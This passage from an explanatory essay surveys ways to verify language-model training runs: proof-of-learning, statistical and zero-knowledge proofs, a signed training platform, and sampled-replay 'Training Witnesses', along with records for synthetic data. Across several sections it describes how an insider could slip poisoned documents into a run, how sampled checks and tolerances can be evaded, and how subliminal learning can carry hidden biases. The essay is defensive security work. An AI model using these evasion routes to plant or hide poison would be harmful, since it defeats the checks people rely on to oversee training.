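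They also found a weakness in how the auditor picked steps. To save time, Jia and colleagues had suggested checking the largest changes in each pass through the data, since a faked record was likely to contain sudden jumps. An attacker who knows this can make the largest changes genuine and hide the false ones among the rest. Choosing steps at random avoids that problem, and exact replay removes the tolerance. Fang and colleagues concluded that proving a version with a tolerance secure would require a better understanding of how deep learning works.

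Proof-of-learning is also designed to stop a different attacker, the forger, who wants to avoid the expense of training. The administrator doesn't mind if the company pays for the full training run, as long as the model learns the wrong thing.

### Statistical and cryptographic proofs

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof of training data, a check that takes less computation. A language model briefly fits text unusually well after being trained on it, so each checkpoint carries statistical traces of recent batches. The auditor compares these traces with the data the trainer claims to have used.

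This method can show that the model trained on the declared data, but it's much weaker at showing that the model trained on nothing else. If the administrator adds 250 poisoned documents to a run, the traces of the declared data are still there. Liu and Sharma tested the method and found that it couldn't reliably detect added data.

A zero-knowledge proof is much stricter. It lets the trainer convince an auditor that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The trainer first commits to both, which is roughly like publishing their hashes. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the trainer can then prove that, at each step, it ran the committed data through the model, calculated the adjustments to the weights and applied them correctly. Software can combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any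 training or rely on a sample.

The drawback is that the proofs take a lot of computation to produce. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single model answer, because it is long, often random, and each step builds on the results of the last. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, each update to the company's 70 billion weights would take nearly two hours to prove on the same hardware, and a large run can have hundreds of thousands of updates.

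*zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for language models with up to 13 billion weights. It adds up the measured times of individual operations, run on made-up numbers for one sequence of 512 tokens at a time. The tests did not include training a 13-billion-weight model with a proof for every step.

Some cryptographic methods prove less. One certifies that the final model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, and the resources it needs don't depend on how long training took. A backdoored model could pass if those inputs don't contain its trigger. ZkAudit, another system in the survey, lets an auditor ask questions about the committed data later. If someone discovered a suspicious trigger phrase, the auditor might be able to check whether the data contained it without seeing the rest of the data.

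### A platform that keeps the record

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, January 2026) avoids compute-heavy proofs by putting a third party in control of the training. Engineers can send its platform only a dataset, a model and settings. They can't log in to the machines or run their own scripts. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment, and signs the result as an "AI bill of materials", a standard-format list of what went into the model.

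This would stop an engineer from training on one dataset and declaring another. Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and slowed training negligibly. The protection limits flexibility, however, because the prototype handles only classification and regression tasks (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) in one software framework, TensorFlow.

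It also assumes that whoever runs the platform is honest. If the company's administrator had root on the training machines, they could alter a shard before the platform hashed it, or change the weights before the platform signed them. The bill of materials describes the start and end of the job, so it wouldn't help an auditor find an edit in between. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding protected hardware later, but left it out at first because it ties the platform to particular chips and has had security flaws.

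### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system, from September 2026, aims to show that a run had no undeclared updates, while leaving engineers free to use their own training code. For each update it works roughly like this:

1. The system records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and other training state.
2. The training program carries out the update, and the system records new fingerprints.
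3. It computes a random number from the record so far. With a probability of 1%, this number selects the update for checking.
4. If so, the system repeats the update and compares the results.
5. It signs the entry and adds it to the chain.

The trainer can't tell which updates the system will check until committing to the results. The system checks them during training, so an outside auditor only has to examine the finished record.

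Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix W by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the product WQ. An attacker can find changes to W that leave WQ the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that these changes must affect many weights. When the system replays an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, which is more likely to expose a widespread change.

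For a model with 2.02 billion weights split across two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system performs best when training is split across GPUs, so the overhead can be higher in other set-ups. When Liu and Sharma added, removed or swapped training text in amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning, the system detected the change almost every time. They also tried to alter a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but every attempt damaged the model or left a detectable difference.

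The odds of catching tampering by replaying a sample of updates depend on how many updates are false. If 250 poisoned documents each went into a different update, replaying 1% of updates would catch at least one about 92% of the time. If only one update were false, the check would miss it 99% of the time. The company could check more updates, but training would take longer.

The more serious problem for the company is who controls the machine. The signing program runs next to the training code, and the practical version relies on obfuscation, scrambling the program so that the trainer can't extract its keys or imitate it. In 2004, cryptographers broke a well-known early design of this kind, which Liu and Sharma cite. That doesn't mean theirs is broken, but they present its security as an engineering assumption. They also assume that a dishonest trainer has "full user-level control", which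 may not include everything an administrator can do as root. A version with cryptographic proofs would avoid the obfuscation but run more slowly.

| Scheme | Largest test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Small image classifiers | Forgers can exploit the tolerance |
| Proof of training data | Language models | Misses added data |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cost estimates for up to 13 billion weights, without a full run | Very slow |
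| AIBoMGen | TensorFlow classification and regression | Trusts the platform's operator |
| Open-1B | A full run with 1.61 billion weights | About 5 times slower, and someone has to replay the steps |
| Training Witnesses | Language models with up to 2.02 billion weights | Relies on an obfuscated program |

Open-1B is the most convincing test on a language model because Gensyn recorded a complete training run, whereas Liu and Sharma timed their largest models over only 100 million tokens. The company's model is more than 30 times as large as Open-1B or Liu and Sharma's largest models, and none of these projects has tested its scheme on a full run of that size.

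### When another model wrote the data

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote. A hash identifies this text as well as any other, but the record should also name the model that generated it, because some harmful influences may not be visible in the text.

The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed any answer that contained anything other than properly formatted numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though somebody inspecting its training data would have seen only numbers.

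The effect is fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with different training methods. They found the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model mentioned wolves in about 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The company's main training run updates all the weights, so this version of the effect may not be a danger there.

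I would still record the source. Many companies use LoRA, and *Phantom Transfer* showed that short, harmless-looking answers could carry a bias past every filter the team tried. If the company later learns that a model was compromised, a record of which shards that model wrote is far more useful than searching the text again.

Besides the model's name, the record should include the hash of its weights, the full prompt, the sampling settings and the seed. The prompt matters because the preference in the cat experiment came from the system prompt, so a hash of the first model's weights would have looked normal. With deterministic software, an auditor could use this record to generate part of the data again and compare the hashes. This isn't possible when the company buys answers from another developer's online service, because it can't see the weights. It can only record the model name and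 version that the service reports, the date and its own prompts.

### An honest record of a poisoned batch

Neither a lock nor a training record can detect poison that was in a shard before the company first hashed it. The record is accurate and every replay produces the same weights, but the model is still poisoned. A zero-knowledge proof would also pass, because it shows only that the trainer used the committed data correctly. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping auditable records of the data and also filtering it for poison.

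The record is useful once someone discovers poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned data may leave no obvious sign in the finished model, so investigators may be unable to identify the cause from the weights. With the record, they can start from a suspicious shard and list every model trained on it. They can also see who signed the shard and when, and rule out data that the model was never trained on.

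The company can also use it to work out how much training to repeat. If the run read the 10,000 shards in order, each of the 1,000 segments covered ten shards. A poisoned shard numbered 4,217 would fall in segment 422, so the company could go back to the checkpoint from the end of segment 421 and repeat the remaining 58% of the run. Shuffling individual documents would have made undeclared poison easier to catch by replay, but it would also have made recovery harder. With 250 poisoned documents spread evenly through the run, the first would probably appear within about the first 1%, and the company would have to repeat nearly everything.

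The company can do this only if it still has the files, so it should keep the data and some of the locked checkpoints for at least as long as it uses the model.
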